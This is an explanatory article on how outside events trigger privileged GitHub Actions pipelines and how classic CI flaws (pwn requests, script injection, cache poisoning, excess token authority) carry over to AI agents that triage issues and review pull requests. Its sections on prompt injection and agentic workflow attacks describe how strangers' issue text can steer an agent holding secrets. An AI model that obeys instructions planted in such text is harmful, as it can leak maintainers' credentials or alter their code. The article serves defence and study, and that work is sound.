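# What Past Attacks on CI Pipeline Triggers Predict for Event-Driven AI Agents

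## How outside events start privileged pipelines and AI agents

Continuous integration (CI) is the practice of building and testing software automatically every time somebody changes its code. A pipeline is the series of automatic steps that does this. GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, offers pipelines through a service called GitHub Actions. GitHub introduced the service in 2018 to let any event in a project start a program, and added CI a year later. According to GitHub figures cited in *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows* (Houwing, 2026), the service ran about 23 million jobs a day in early 2024 and has since reached 71 million. Public and open-source projects alone used 11.5 billion minutes of it in 2025.

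On a public project, anyone with an account, including a stranger, can report a bug or propose a change, and either act may start a program that runs with the project's own passwords and permissions. That program used to be a script in which a maintainer had written every command. In a growing number of projects, it now includes an AI agent, a language model that reads the stranger's report and can use tools to act on it.

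### Repositories, issues and pull requests

A repository is a project's folder and the recorded history of every file in it. Anyone can read a public repository, but only people with write access can change it. In its glossary, GitHub uses the term "collaborators" for people the owner has invited to make changes. The people who look after the repository day to day are its maintainers.

An outsider can open an issue, which is a bug report, suggestion or question with a title, a body and a discussion thread. Maintainers sort, or triage, incoming issues by attaching labels such as "bug" or "question". To propose a change to the code, an outsider makes a personal copy of the repository, called a fork, edits the copy, and sends a pull request, which asks the maintainers to merge the edits into the original. A fork pull request changes nothing in the project until a collaborator accepts it, but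 a pipeline that tests the proposed code has to run it, perhaps before anyone has read it.

### Workflows, runners and credentials

A workflow is a file of instructions, kept in the repository, that GitHub Actions runs when a named event occurs. This event, called the trigger, could be an opened issue, a comment or a pull request. GitHub explains in its introduction to the service that a workflow consists of one or more jobs, and each job consists of steps that run in order. A step is either a script or an action, which is a reusable component that somebody else may have written and published. Each job runs on its own machine, called a runner. The steps in a job share that runner, so later steps can read files that earlier ones wrote.

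A workflow needs credentials to do anything beyond its runner. Owners can store secrets, such as the password to a package registry or the key to a paid service, and a workflow can read a secret only if the workflow file explicitly includes it, according to GitHub's *Secrets*. GitHub also automatically creates a job token, GITHUB_TOKEN, at the start of each job and limits it to the repository that contains the workflow. The token expires when the job ends or, on GitHub's own runners, after six hours at most.

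The token's permissions depend on the settings and on the repository's age. Houwing recounts that in the early years every workflow received a token that could read and write almost everything in the repository. GitHub (2021) then introduced a permissions key, which lists the token's permissions in the workflow file. Any permission left off the list is set to none. Read-only became the default in February 2023, but only for new organisations and repositories. Owners of older ones had to opt in, so workflows in a repository from 2020 may still receive the broad token if its maintainers never changed the setting.

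A privileged run is one that holds secrets or a token that can change the repository. Attackers want to get their text or code into a privileged run, either directly or through a less privileged one.

### One issue, handled by a fixed script

When a stranger opens an issue on a public repository, GitHub creates a record of the event with the title and body as the stranger typed them, the issue number and the account name. It then finds the workflows triggered by opened issues, assigns a runner and creates the job token. Any step can then read the record's fields through `github.event`, according to GitHub's *Triggering a workflow*.

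The workflow file determines what happens next. In GitHub's labelling tutorial, the workflow has one job, which has one step and permission only to write to issues. The step authenticates with the job token and passes the issue's number and the word "triage" to GitHub's command-line tool, which adds the label so that maintainers can filter for issues that still need sorting. The stranger controls only when this happens, because GitHub assigns the number and a maintainer chose the label beforehand. The event record also contains the issue's title and body, but the script doesn't use them.

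The new label doesn't start a second workflow either. GitHub ignores events caused by a job token, with a couple of exceptions for manual and programmatic starts, to prevent endless loops. If the maintainer had used a personal access token, a credential that stands in for a person's password, the label would have started every workflow that waits for labels. The choice of credential therefore determines whether one outside event can start further workflows, and the two versions in GitHub's documentation differ by only one line.

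A fixed script can still be unsafe. If it inserts an issue's title into a shell command, the shell may run part of the title as a separate command. This is called script injection, and it is one of several classes of flaw that long predate agents. GitHub (2023) therefore advised maintainers to think of a workflow as a program that an external user can start, and to treat titles and bodies as untrusted input.

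### The same issue, handled by an agent

GitHub Next's *Meet the Workflows* (2026), from a GitHub team that has built and run a collection of such agents, describes the same chore done by a language model. The workflow again starts when somebody opens or reopens an issue. Instead of a script, the workflow file contains a few sentences of plain English that tell the model to list the open unlabelled issues, analyse each one's title and body, search the codebase for context, choose one of seven labels, and post a comment explaining the choice to the issue's author. GitHub Next calls triage the "hello world" of agentic workflows. An agentic workflow is one in which a model reads the event's content and can use tools or shape later steps.

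In this file, the agent itself has permission only to read issues. It can propose a label, but a separate mechanism, which accepts only the seven listed labels, attaches it. This arrangement is known as a staged write. The instructions also tell the agent to go through every unlabelled issue, including those that did not trigger the run, so an issue that one stranger opens today can cause the agent to read what another stranger wrote last week. GitHub Next's tool has a lockdown mode that hides issues written by people without write access, but a triage agent needs to read those issues, and the team names public triage as one of the rare cases for switching the mode off.

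OpenAI's repository for Codex, its coding agent, divides the work differently. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) print a simplified version of its issue labeller in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*. The first job places the issue's title and body in the model's prompt, next to the maintainers' instructions, and asks for a list of labels. The second job is an ordinary script, with no model, that attaches each label on the list. The script's behaviour still depends on the stranger's wording, because that wording can influence the model's answer. The second job can probably do little harm, since a label has to exist in the repository before anyone can attach it. The possible harm from the first job is harder to bound, because the agent there can use whatever tools and credentials the workflow gives it.

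The same label might appear on the issue page in all three cases, but the cases differ in what else could have happened. A reviewer can read the tutorial's script and see that it can take only one action. An agent's file sets its permissions, tools and permitted outputs, and within those limits the model chooses its actions at run time, based on text that includes the stranger's. How much the limits allow arguably matters more than how the instructions are worded. An agent restricted to seven labels can do little. One that can comment can post any text, and one with a shell and a write token can do much of what a maintainer could.

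### Why a stranger's event carries any authority

The safest arrangement would be to give no authority to a run that a stranger started. GitHub did roughly this for pull requests from forks of public repositories, running their workflows with a read-only token and no secrets. But a workflow can't add labels or comments with a read-only token. GitHub (2020) said the restriction made such routine tasks "very difficult" and announced a second pull-request trigger, pull_request_target, which provides a write token and access to secrets.

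In its 2021 announcement, GitHub described the job token as able to write to several of its interfaces unless the run came from a fork pull request. That exception never covered issues, so a run started by a stranger's issue kept write access. This presumably seemed reasonable while only scripts handled issues, because an issue, unlike a pull request, brings no code to execute. The reasoning is weaker when an agent handles the issue, since an agent can act on the issue's text.

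An agent's workflow also usually needs an API key, the credential that lets the model's provider charge an account for each run. The owner of a repository that uses OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action* supplies this key and sets the permissions Codex runs under. The key is a secret, and under the ordinary trigger a fork pull request gets no secrets, so an agent that depends on a stored key cannot review an outsider's code. Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) encountered this restriction while setting up the tests for *GitInject*, which attacked live workflows in throwaway repositories. They changed the trigger of Google's Gemini workflow to pull_request_target so that fork pull requests could reach its secrets.

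A maintainer could instead approve each run by hand. Isbarov and colleagues accept that withholding approval would prevent every attack they consider. But the contribution would then not get the automated service, and approving the run would bring back the exposure. If a project installed the agent because nobody had time to read the issues, manual approval removes much of the benefit.

### Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta

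Prompt injection occurs when a language model follows text written by an outsider as an instruction, although the workflow supplied that text as data. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term, explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that he named it after SQL injection, an older attack in which text from a web form runs as part of a database command. The operator's instructions and the outsider's issue reach the model as one sequence of tokens, the fragments of text that it processes, and the model cannot reliably prioritize one part over another by its origin. Wang and colleagues distinguish prompt injection from script injection because the attacker needs only wording that steers the model, not valid code. Willison also distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which a user persuades a model to embarrass its maker; developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss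 prompt injection as irrelevant to them. Models have improved since he wrote, and Isbarov and colleagues describe the leading ones as increasingly resistant to instructions planted in an issue or a pull request description. But this resistance is probabilistic, because models do not respond identically every time and an attacker can rephrase without limit. Willison writes that the 95% catch rate some products advertise is a failing grade in web security.

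The damage from a successful injection depends on what else the agent can reach. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. His example is GitHub's official MCP server, a connector that lets a model operate GitHub as a tool. It let a model read public issues that an attacker might have filed, read private repositories, and open pull requests that exposed the private material. Isbarov and colleagues find the same combination in CI agents, which read outsiders' text while holding a job token and can post public comments. Removing any one of the three elements stops the theft, and Willison reports that vendors have usually removed the way to send data out. A public triage agent has to read strangers' text and often has to reply in public, so the remaining option is to remove its access to private data.

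The trifecta tests for theft but not sabotage. A stranger can still prompt an agent without access to secrets to attach wrong labels or alter files, if the agent's permissions allow it. Wang and colleagues include such actions among the attacker's aims.

### How many projects run such agents

In September 2026 Isbarov and colleagues used GitHub's code search to count workflow files that refer to the agents of three large AI companies. They found roughly 30,300 for Anthropic's Claude Code Action, 2,200 for OpenAI's Codex Action and 1,600 for Google's Gemini CLI Action. These counts don't measure how often each workflow runs or how many let an outsider start the agent, and a file that refers to two of the products would be counted twice. A search for the action's name would also miss the workflows that start an agent from an ordinary script step instead of the published action, so in that respect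 the figures are probably too low.

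## Classes of CI trigger flaw

Most attacks on pipeline triggers depend on more than one mistake, so a single incident may belong to several classes. Naming each mistake separately is more useful than naming the whole chain after its most striking part, as accounts of these attacks tend to do, because each mistake has its own precondition and remedy. In the first four classes of flaw, a stranger's event influences a privileged run: the run executes the stranger's code, executes the stranger's text as a command, relies on a check that fails, or trusts something that a less privileged run left behind. The fifth class, excess authority, determines how much damage an attack can do but does not start one.

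Most of the cases below come from GitHub, but the design that permits them is older than GitHub Actions. *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan et al., 2022) compared GitHub's service with Jenkins, Travis CI, CircleCI and GitLab, which all offered CI before GitHub did. Jenkins, like GitHub, gave pipelines write access to the code by default, and it hid secrets in build logs only if the owner installed a plugin. On Jenkins, CircleCI and GitLab, as on GitHub, a pull request could add a new pipeline that ran before anyone merged the request. The comparison describes the services as they stood around 2021, so it does not show when these behaviours began.

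### Outsider code in a privileged run

This class of flaw requires that a stranger can start a run that holds secrets or a write token, that the workflow fetches the stranger's code into that run, and that a later step executes the code. According to GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target*, fetching the code is harmless until a build or test command uses it. GitHub Security Lab, the company's security research team, lists many places where a contributor can put code that such a command will run, including build scripts, new tests and package installation scripts. The Lab calls a fork pull request that exploits this flaw a pwn request.

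One early case came from a fault in the CI service, not in a project's workflow. Travis CI, which many open-source projects used before GitHub Actions existed, was supposed to withhold secrets from builds of fork pull requests, but from 3 to 10 September 2021 some of these builds could read them. Its documentation, which The Register (2021) quoted, warned that such access would leave maintainers with no protection, since anyone can fork a public repository. *CVE-2021-41077* in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, lists signing keys, access credentials and API tokens among the data that a stranger could have printed during a build.

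One of the affected projects was conda-forge, a community that packages scientific software. Becker (2021) recounts in *Travis CI Security Incident* that a core developer noticed packages from fork pull requests arriving in the project's public channel. Travis CI had passed the project's encrypted secrets to those builds, so their ordinary upload step published packages from unmerged pull requests without anyone intending it. Becker knew of no attack on conda-forge through the flaw.

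The standard remedy is to run outsiders' code only where there is nothing to steal. On GitHub, a workflow under the ordinary pull request trigger builds the fork's code without secrets, and a second workflow with a write token then posts the result. A privileged run may still handle the fork's files as data. GitHub Security Lab considers it safe to compare two versions or search the text, as long as no step executes anything from the pull request. The pull_request_target trigger is the best-known route to this flaw, but a workflow that starts on a comment, or when another workflow finishes, is equally exposed if it fetches and runs a fork's code.

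### Outsider text run as a command

In this class of flaw, a stranger needs only a text field, provided the workflow puts the text where an interpreter, such as the shell, will read it as code. On GitHub, this usually happens through placeholders. Before a script step starts, GitHub replaces each placeholder with its value and writes the result to a temporary script, so the shell receives the maintainer's words and the stranger's with nothing to distinguish them. Lobacevski (2021), in *Keeping your GitHub Actions and workflows secure Part 2*, points out that besides obvious sources such as titles and comments, branch names and email addresses can carry such text, despite limits on the characters they may contain.

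For a hacking contest in 2020, Lobacevski's colleague Bas Alberts wrote a deliberately flawed action that built a system command from an issue's body. Lobacevski then started finding similar actions in real use, including Atlassian's gajira-comment, which copied comments from GitHub into the ticket tracker Jira. The action had its own template language, but its documentation mistakenly told users to insert the comment with GitHub's placeholders. GitHub filled in the comment, and the action then evaluated the result, including any template expression the commenter had typed. Such an expression could run arbitrary code on the runner.

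Lobacevski recommends storing the text in an environment variable, a named value that the shell looks up while the script is running, so that the text never becomes part of the script. Filtering out dangerous characters is less reliable. *ARGUS* (Muralee, Koishybayev and colleagues, 2023) describes a workflow in the Dynamo project that removed quotation marks from an issue's body before using it in a command. The shell could still execute other parts of the body, and the run held a token that would be valuable to an attacker.

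### Missing, bypassed and outdated checks

Some workflows are supposed to check a person or a change before starting a privileged run. This class of flaw requires that the check never happens, that an outsider can pass it, or that it no longer applies to what the runner will execute.

The "safe to test" label is an early example. A maintainer reads a fork pull request and attaches the label, which starts the privileged run. Strangers can't attach labels, but GitHub Security Lab warned in 2021 that the contributor could push new changes after the approval and before the run started, so the runner could execute code the maintainer hadn't reviewed. The Lab accepted the label only as a temporary measure. In May 2025, the security researcher Adnan Khan described a variation of this flaw, which GitHub fixed.

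Other checks fail because they rely on a poor proxy for trust. In 2021, after attackers had used pull requests to mine cryptocurrency on GitHub's runners, GitHub began requiring a maintainer to approve runs from first-time contributors. Koishybayev and colleagues objected that an attacker could first submit a useful change and then attack with the second. GitHub also gave full privileges to pull requests between two branches of the same repository, assuming that only people with write access could open one, but Muralee and colleagues found that any user could. For years a workflow could also approve a pull request, which Houwing notes was enough to satisfy a rule requiring approval. In 2022 GitHub added a setting to prevent this, but still allowed workflows to approve pull requests by default.

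A reliable check tests whether the person currently has write access and ties the approval to the exact commit (the saved version of the code) that a maintainer read. The maintainer still has to read the code carefully, which is presumably why the Lab preferred to remove the run's privileges, so that a hasty approval would do little harm.

### Influence passed from one run to another

A run with no secrets can still do damage if it can alter something that a privileged run later uses without checking. This usually happens through caches, which keep downloaded or built files to save time in later runs, or artifacts, which are files that a run saves for people or other workflows. A chained workflow, which starts when another one finishes, often reads such an artifact.

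The remedy for pwn requests creates one of these channels, because it splits the work between two workflows and the unprivileged one passes a result to the privileged one. GitHub Security Lab noted this when it recommended the split. A privileged workflow can safely read a pull request's number from an artifact if it handles the number as data, but it cannot safely run a program that the unprivileged workflow built from a fork's code.

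In an early demonstration in 2024, Houwing recounts, Khan showed that a workflow with a read-only token and no secrets could poison a repository's cache and, through it, attack the workflow that publishes releases. Attackers used the technique that December against Ultralytics, a computer vision library. *Turning Almost Nothing into a Supply Chain Compromise of Angular* describes a longer attack path that Khan found a year later. It began with a standard script injection in a minor repository, where running code had no impact on its own, and led through several steps to the main repository of Angular, Google's web framework. A reviewer who rated the minor repository in isolation would probably have called the injection harmless. Google has fixed the flaw.

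The standard remedy is for privileged runs to accept data from less privileged runs only if they can validate it, and to build anything they execute or publish from trusted sources. Platforms can also restrict what passes between runs. GitHub now lets pull_request_target runs read the default branch's cache but not add or overwrite entries, unless the workflow's author explicitly opts out.

### Excess authority

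The last class covers what an attacker can use after getting into a run. It requires the run to have more access than its task needs: a token that can write to the whole repository, stored credentials that no step needs, or an open connection to the internet.

This authority is easy to overlook because much of it never appears in the workflow file. In 2021 GitHub Security Lab explained that a workflow that tests fork code under the privileged trigger is vulnerable even if it refers to no secrets, because the write token is in the runner's memory. The standard action for fetching code also saved the token to disk by default, where any later step could read it. Koishybayev and colleagues found that GitHub decrypted every secret named in a workflow into a file on the runner, so a step could read secrets that the author had passed only to a different step. Of the services they compared, only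 GitLab kept secrets from steps that had no explicit permission to use them.

Credentials can also leave the runner by accident. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found GitHub tokens in the downloadable build artifacts of well-known open-source projects, including some owned by Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services.

GitHub hides secrets in its logs, but Lobacevski explains that code on the runner can print a secret in an altered form or send it to an outside server. The job token expires, but an attacker who automates the theft can use it before then. The remedy is therefore to remove unneeded authority before the job runs, by granting the token only the permissions the job uses, leaving out secrets it doesn't need, configuring the step that fetches the code not to save the token, and restricting which servers the runner can contact.

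### How these classes relate to OWASP's list

GitHub Security Lab's 2021 series on securing workflows covered pwn requests in its first part and untrusted text in its second. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, has one that applies to any CI service, called the Top 10 CI/CD Security Risks. One entry is "poisoned pipeline execution", in which an attacker gets the pipeline to run malicious code.

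MITRE, a US non-profit, has since added an entry for the term to ATT&CK, its catalogue of attackers' techniques. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1677 Poisoned Pipeline Execution* reproduces the distinction between a direct form, in which the attacker changes the pipeline's configuration file, and an indirect form, in which the attacker changes a file the configuration refers to, such as a build script. Palo Alto Networks' *Poisoned Pipeline Execution (PPE)* (2023) adds a public form for repositories that accept pull requests from anyone.

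All of these forms involve outsider code, but whether a defence works depends on whether the form is direct or indirect. For example, the pull_request_target trigger stops the direct form because it takes the workflow file from the repository's default branch, where a fork can't replace it. The indirect form still works whenever the workflow then runs the fork's build script.

The term describes where the attacker's code went, but explains much less about why the pipeline trusted it. A pwn request and a poisoned cache can end with the same program running in the same release job, but the first is fixed by using a different trigger and the second by using a separate cache. Incident reports sometimes classify attacks by cause instead. Datadog Security Labs' *The case for GitHub Actions security after recent supply chain attacks* (2026) attributes three prominent attacks to pwn requests, untrusted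 input and compromised credentials. Pwn requests correspond to outsider code, and untrusted input to outsider text. An attacker with stolen credentials needs no trigger flaw, though one may have exposed the credentials in the first place.

### How common the flaws are

Koishybayev and colleagues made the first large count. They looked for repositories where GitHub's automation account had been active between 2019 and July 2021, and obtained 447,238 workflows from 213,854 repositories. They reported that 99.8% of the workflows had more privileges than they should, based on how many files used GitHub's key for limiting the token's privileges. Only about 900 did. GitHub had introduced the key in 2021, so the figure mostly reflects the default at the time. The sample also leans towards workflows that write to GitHub, because the search would have missed projects whose workflows only ran tests.

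Their other headline figure is that a pull request could trigger 23.7% of the workflows and have them use code from the repository. This overstates how many were open to pwn requests, because most of these workflows used the ordinary trigger, which gives a fork's code no privileges. A stranger could get computing time from them and little more. The more dangerous pull_request_target trigger appeared in 8,874 workflows, or 1.9%, and not all of them would have run the fork's code.

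Muralee and colleagues asked the narrower question of how often an outsider's text reaches a command. Their tool, ARGUS, marks every field that an outsider can control and follows it from step to step, including through the code of third-party actions. In November and December 2022 they collected 2,778,483 workflows from about a million repositories, and ARGUS flagged 27,465 of them. About 60% of these had no impact on the repository, for example because the run had a read-only token and no secrets.

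The researchers then checked by hand all 3,643 high-severity alerts and a random 1,000 from each of the two lower levels. They confirmed 5,298 of these 5,643 cases, and 4,307 were serious enough to compromise a repository. The 4,307 is a minimum, because more than 6,000 medium-severity alerts were left unchecked. If those were as accurate as the sample, the total would be about 10,600, or one workflow in 260. Many of the medium-severity cases require a maintainer to approve something first, but a stranger could exploit the confirmed high-severity cases alone. Those make up about one workflow in 840.

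Simple pattern matching missed most of the serious cases. A query written by GitHub's security team found 1,527 of the 4,307, even after Muralee and colleagues had extended it. The comparison favors ARGUS because the list consisted of its own confirmed findings, but the flaws the query missed were real. Few of the affected repositories accepted private vulnerability reports, so the researchers first had to open 1,730 public issues asking maintainers to enable private reporting. When the researchers published, maintainers had fixed only 93 of the workflows.

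In 2026, Novee, a company that sells AI-based penetration testing, scanned 30,000 "high-impact" repositories, according to *Novee Uncovers Cordyceps, the Latest Threat to CI/CD Pipelines*. It flagged 654 and confirmed that anyone with a free account could fully exploit more than 300, about 1% of those scanned. SecurityWeek's *Exploitable CI/CD Vulnerabilities Expose Millions of Repositories to Hijacking* lists projects from Microsoft, Google, Apache and Cloudflare among them, along with Black, the Python Software Foundation's code formatter. The "millions" in that headline is Novee's extrapolation. In the typical case, a stranger's pull request or comment starts a low-privilege workflow, whose output then reaches a workflow that can log in to cloud services. This combines outsider text with influence passed between runs, and Novee argues that scanners miss it because each workflow looks correct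 on its own.

Also in 2026, the security company Kaspersky scanned about 130,000 pipelines in about 30,000 popular repositories. According to Kaspersky's *Potential Threat*, only 10% of the repositories raised no concerns. But Kaspersky counted departures from recommended practice rather than working attacks, and IT-Online reports that it rated only 0.4% of its more than 250,000 findings as high risk, which would be about 1,000. The four studies count different things in different populations, so they don't show whether workflows have become safer since 2021. Poor practice was very common in all four, but where researchers checked whether repositories were exploitable, a stranger could attack at most a small percentage of them.

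### Why the tj-actions compromise is a dependency problem

In March 2025 attackers took over tj-actions/changed-files, a third-party action that lists changed files for a workflow. Wiz's *Primer on GitHub Actions Security* reports 22,000 affected repositories. Houwing traces the attack to an earlier compromise of another action, reviewdog/action-setup, which most likely exposed the access token of the tj-actions bot.

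In this incident, the victims' workflows loaded the altered action the next time they ran, no matter who started them. Even a maintainer's own push was enough. People often discuss the incident together with pwn requests, but it did not depend on the victims' triggers. Stricter actor checks would have protected nobody, and replacing `pull_request_target` with the ordinary `pull_request` trigger would not have helped a workflow that ran only on pushes.

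The precondition was that a workflow referred to someone else's code by a name that could later point to different code. A workflow can refer to an action by a version tag or by a commit's hash, which identifies the commit's exact contents. An action's owner, or anyone who has stolen the owner's credentials, can move a tag to different code. Koishybayev and colleagues had measured this four years earlier as a separate property, which they called code control. Fewer than 2% of the repositories they studied followed GitHub's advice to use hashes, although 97% ran at least one action from a creator whom GitHub had not verified. CircleCI, unlike GitHub, always returned the same code for a given version.

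ARGUS found that another action from the same publisher, tj-actions/branch-names, inserted branch names unsafely into a command. A stranger could exploit any workflow that used the action by choosing the name of a branch. Although the flaw was in a dependency, it was an ordinary trigger flaw, because nobody had tampered with the action and the harmful text came from the stranger's event. Excess authority matters in both cases, since the secrets and permissions of each affected run limited what an attacker could take.

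### The test of recurrence

An AI agent that has replaced a fixed script may have the same flaw as the script, a different one, or none. To tell which, we can ask whether the precondition for that class of flaw still holds when a model does the script's work and, if it does, whether the old remedy still removes that precondition.

Script injection shows why both are necessary. Suppose a workflow passes an issue's title to an agent. The stranger still controls the title, and the run still contains something that can treat it as an instruction, so the class recurs. The precondition is also wider, because the text no longer has to be valid code. The old remedy was to put the title in an environment variable, which keeps it out of the shell script. That fails here because the agent reads the same words either way.

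The passive-data exception for pwn requests has a similar problem. A program that compares two versions of a file can't follow instructions written in the file, but a model that reviews the difference might. The exception therefore doesn't hold for model reviews, though the old advice to withhold secrets and write access would still limit the damage.

The table gives the corresponding questions for each class.

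| Class | Does the precondition still hold? | Does the old remedy still work? |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider code | Can the agent, or a tool it uses, run code from a fork? | Can the agent do its job without secrets or write access? |
| Outsider text | Does the agent read text that a stranger wrote? | Does keeping the text out of the script stop it from steering the run? |
| Failed checks | Can a stranger start the agent, or change what it reads after approval? | Does the check cover everyone whose text the agent reads, or only the person who started it? |
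| Influence passed between runs | Does a privileged run use the agent's output or a cache that the agent can alter? | Can a later step validate the output as plain data? |
| Excess authority | Does the agent hold access that its task doesn't need? | Do narrower permissions still limit the harm when the agent chooses its own actions? |

The test works only if the preconditions are specific. "Untrusted input reaches a powerful system" would fit almost any security incident, so every class would recur by definition. The presence of an agent isn't enough to count as a recurrence either. If a workflow calls a model in one step and pastes an issue's title into a shell command in another, an attack through the second step is plain script injection, and passing the title through an environment variable would have prevented it.

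Wang and colleagues examined 1,033 AI-assisted actions and found that only 21 offered an explicit check on who was calling them. An attack on one of the others would show that the precondition holds, but not whether an actor check could have stopped the attack.

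## Pull requests that run with the target repository's secrets

Pwn requests have been publicly documented for six years, mostly in connection with one GitHub trigger, `pull_request_target`. GitHub added the trigger in 2020, its security researchers warned about it in 2021, and it scheduled a default block on the trigger for 2 December 2026. The flaw barely changed in that time, but the fixes moved from advice to workflow authors towards limits that GitHub imposes itself.

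### What the second trigger changed

GitHub added `pull_request_target` so that workflows could label and comment on pull requests from forks. It responds to the same events as the ordinary `pull_request` trigger. In *De-fanging dangerous triggers in GitHub Actions across an organization*, Fiedler and Larson (2026) note that the two look almost the same in a workflow file. Mike Fiedler works on security at PyPI, the public index of Python packages, and Seth Larson works on security at the Python Software Foundation (PSF), the non-profit behind the language.

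The differences, according to GitHub, are these:

| | `pull_request`, from a fork | `pull_request_target` |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow file | The pull request's own version | The version on the target repository's default branch |
| Code fetched, unless the author specifies otherwise | The target's code with the pull request merged in | The default branch |
| Job token | Read-only | Can write, unless the workflow restricts it |
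| Stored secrets | Withheld | Available |

Each trigger's design makes sense on its own. A stranger can rewrite the workflow file under `pull_request`, so GitHub gives the run no credentials worth stealing. Under `pull_request_target`, the maintainers wrote every instruction in the workflow, so GitHub trusts the run as much as one triggered by a push, which only collaborators can make. A pwn request runs a stranger's code with the credentials that `pull_request_target` provides.

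GitHub says developers often choose this trigger because their tests need a secret, for example to download packages from a private registry. But under this trigger, the checkout step, which copies the repository's files to the runner, fetches the default branch. The tests would then run on the project's existing code and not test the contribution, so the maintainer changes the step to fetch the pull request. The change takes one line and probably looks like a bug fix to a colleague. The harm comes only in the next step, when the tests run. Configuration files and dependencies that arrive with the code can also run commands, so a workflow file can be unsafe even if it contains no obvious build step.

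### Four years of advice

GitHub Security Lab described this pattern in 2021 and explained how to avoid it, but the trigger and the checkout step kept working as before. A project got the fix only if someone working on it read the article and edited the workflow file. *GitHub Actions is a trap* (2026) matches the workflow behind that year's compromise of Trivy, a security scanner, to an example the Lab published in 2021 as a mistake to avoid.

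Maintainers who looked for advice could also miss it. In May 2025, after an incident at the software company Grafana, wrslatz (2025), a contributor to GitHub's public *docs* repository, wanted to send somebody the official hardening guide but found that it didn't cover fetching and running untrusted code. The Lab's article was on a separate site. GitHub merged the missing advice on 22 September 2025.

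The people who wrote the faulty workflows don't seem to have been unusually negligent. Fiedler and Larson say that the maintainers in the incidents they list "weren't careless", and according to *github actions is the weakest link* (2026), such workflows look like the examples in GitHub's own documentation.

For the first three years, the harm was mostly hypothetical. According to Houwing, the shift from researchers' demonstrations to real attacks came at the end of 2024, when attackers got into Ultralytics. In June 2025, *Dangerous by default* (Chierici, 2025) reported that researchers at the security company Sysdig had gained access to dozens of open-source projects through insecure workflows and had told the maintainers. The attackers who later compromised Nx, a build tool, also used a pwn request, according to Datadog Security Labs.

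A faulty workflow in one project can compromise other projects that use its software. Fiedler and Larson cite an analysis by the security company StepSecurity, which traced the Trivy compromise to a `pull_request_target` workflow that attackers had exploited three weeks earlier. With Trivy's keys, the attackers published a version of the scanner that stole more keys. LiteLLM, a library for calling language models, ran Trivy in the same pipeline that published its packages, so securing its own triggers would not have protected it. In March 2026, malicious releases of LiteLLM and another package, Telnyx, appeared on PyPI.

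The trigger was still widely used in May 2026. *github actions security in python packages* (2026) counted 7,025 repositories behind PyPI packages with triggers that zizmor, a scanner for workflow files, rates as dangerous. A stranger could exploit at most that many, because the scanner reads only the workflow file, not settings that might limit the harm, such as a read-only default for the token. Datadog Security Labs found that 38% of organisations had at least one workflow open to script injection or a dangerous trigger, but this too is weak evidence of how many an attacker could have used for anything serious.

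### Changes to the trigger and the checkout step

Since 8 December 2025, GitHub has always taken the workflow file for `pull_request_target` from the repository's default branch, so maintainers only need to fix the file there. Before then, according to GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025), the file came from the pull request's target branch. Because old branches keep old copies of files, an outsider could open a pull request against a neglected branch and run a vulnerable version of a workflow that the maintainers had already fixed elsewhere, and attackers had done so.

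The same change affected environments, which are named sets of secrets that an owner can reserve for particular branches. GitHub now checks those branch restrictions against the branch or merge that the run executes, not the branch the contributor is proposing. Neither change helped projects whose default branch still contained the faulty workflow.

GitHub addressed that case on 18 June 2026 with version 7 of `actions/checkout`, the standard action for the checkout step. The action now fails if a workflow that runs under `pull_request_target`, or a chained workflow that starts after a pull request's run, tries to check out the code of a fork pull request (GitHub, 2026). This blocks the most common forms of the one-line change described above.

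The restriction covers only this action's checkout of the fork's pull request, so a script step can still fetch the same code with other tools, and the action can still fetch an unrelated third-party repository. Workflows that start on a comment work as before. A workflow author can also turn the protection off with the `allow-unsafe-pr-checkout` input, which GitHub named so that reviewers and scanners would detect it.

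Many workflows use an older version of the action, so GitHub planned to extend the restriction to all supported versions on 16 July 2026. On 15 July it moved the date in an editor's note. By 28 July GitHub (2026) had listed the extension among its shipped changes, and on 30 July TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* (2026) reported that workflows using a floating tag, such as `v4`, had received it automatically. The extension therefore seems to have taken effect in the second half of July.

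Version 1 doesn't get the restriction, and workflows that refer to the action by commit hash get it only when somebody updates the hash. GitHub recommends hashes as protection against tampered actions such as tj-actions/changed-files, so maintainers who had followed that advice had to apply this fix by hand.

### Rules that apply before the workflow file

Also in June 2026, GitHub previewed rules that apply regardless of what a workflow file contains. Owners can set event rules, which list the permitted triggers, and actor rules, which list the people, roles and apps that may start a run. GitHub checks both before the run begins. One event rule can ban `pull_request_target` across a whole organisation, including in repositories nobody has reviewed. An actor rule can let someone with write access change code but not start workflows, although by default they can do both. Owners can first test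 a rule in evaluate mode, which reports the runs it would have blocked.

These rules protect only repositories whose owners set them up. Fiedler and Larson add that an organisation needs a paid Team or Enterprise plan to set one policy for all its repositories, and that owners on the free plan must set it for each repository separately. Volunteer projects have to use this slower method, though they take the most code from strangers and probably have the least time to configure settings.

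On 28 July GitHub announced that, in public repositories, it would also hold runs it identifies as potentially malicious until a collaborator with write access approves them in a logged-in web session. TechRepublic reports that GitHub linked the change to attackers who use stolen credentials to push malicious workflow files, which is a different problem from a pwn request. A faulty workflow that the maintainers wrote may not look suspicious. GitHub has not disclosed what it looks for or how often it expects to be wrong, so nobody outside the company can say how many pwn requests the holds would catch.

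### The default block and how maintainers responded

*GitHub Separates Who Writes Code From Who Runs Your CI* (Smith, 2026) reported in September that GitHub would start blocking `pull_request_target` by default on 2 November. On that day, GitHub postponed permanent enforcement until 2 December (*pull_request_target blocked by default December 2*, 2026). In the meantime, it enforced the block for two hours on 9 November and again on 16 November so that maintainers would see which runs failed.

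The block is an event rule that GitHub adds to public repositories whose owners have not set an event policy. It does not apply to private or internal repositories, or to GitHub Enterprise Server, the version that companies install on their own machines. Owners who depend on the trigger can allow it again for all workflows or for a single workflow file. GitHub does not replace existing policies, so a repository with an older policy that permits the trigger would presumably remain exposed.

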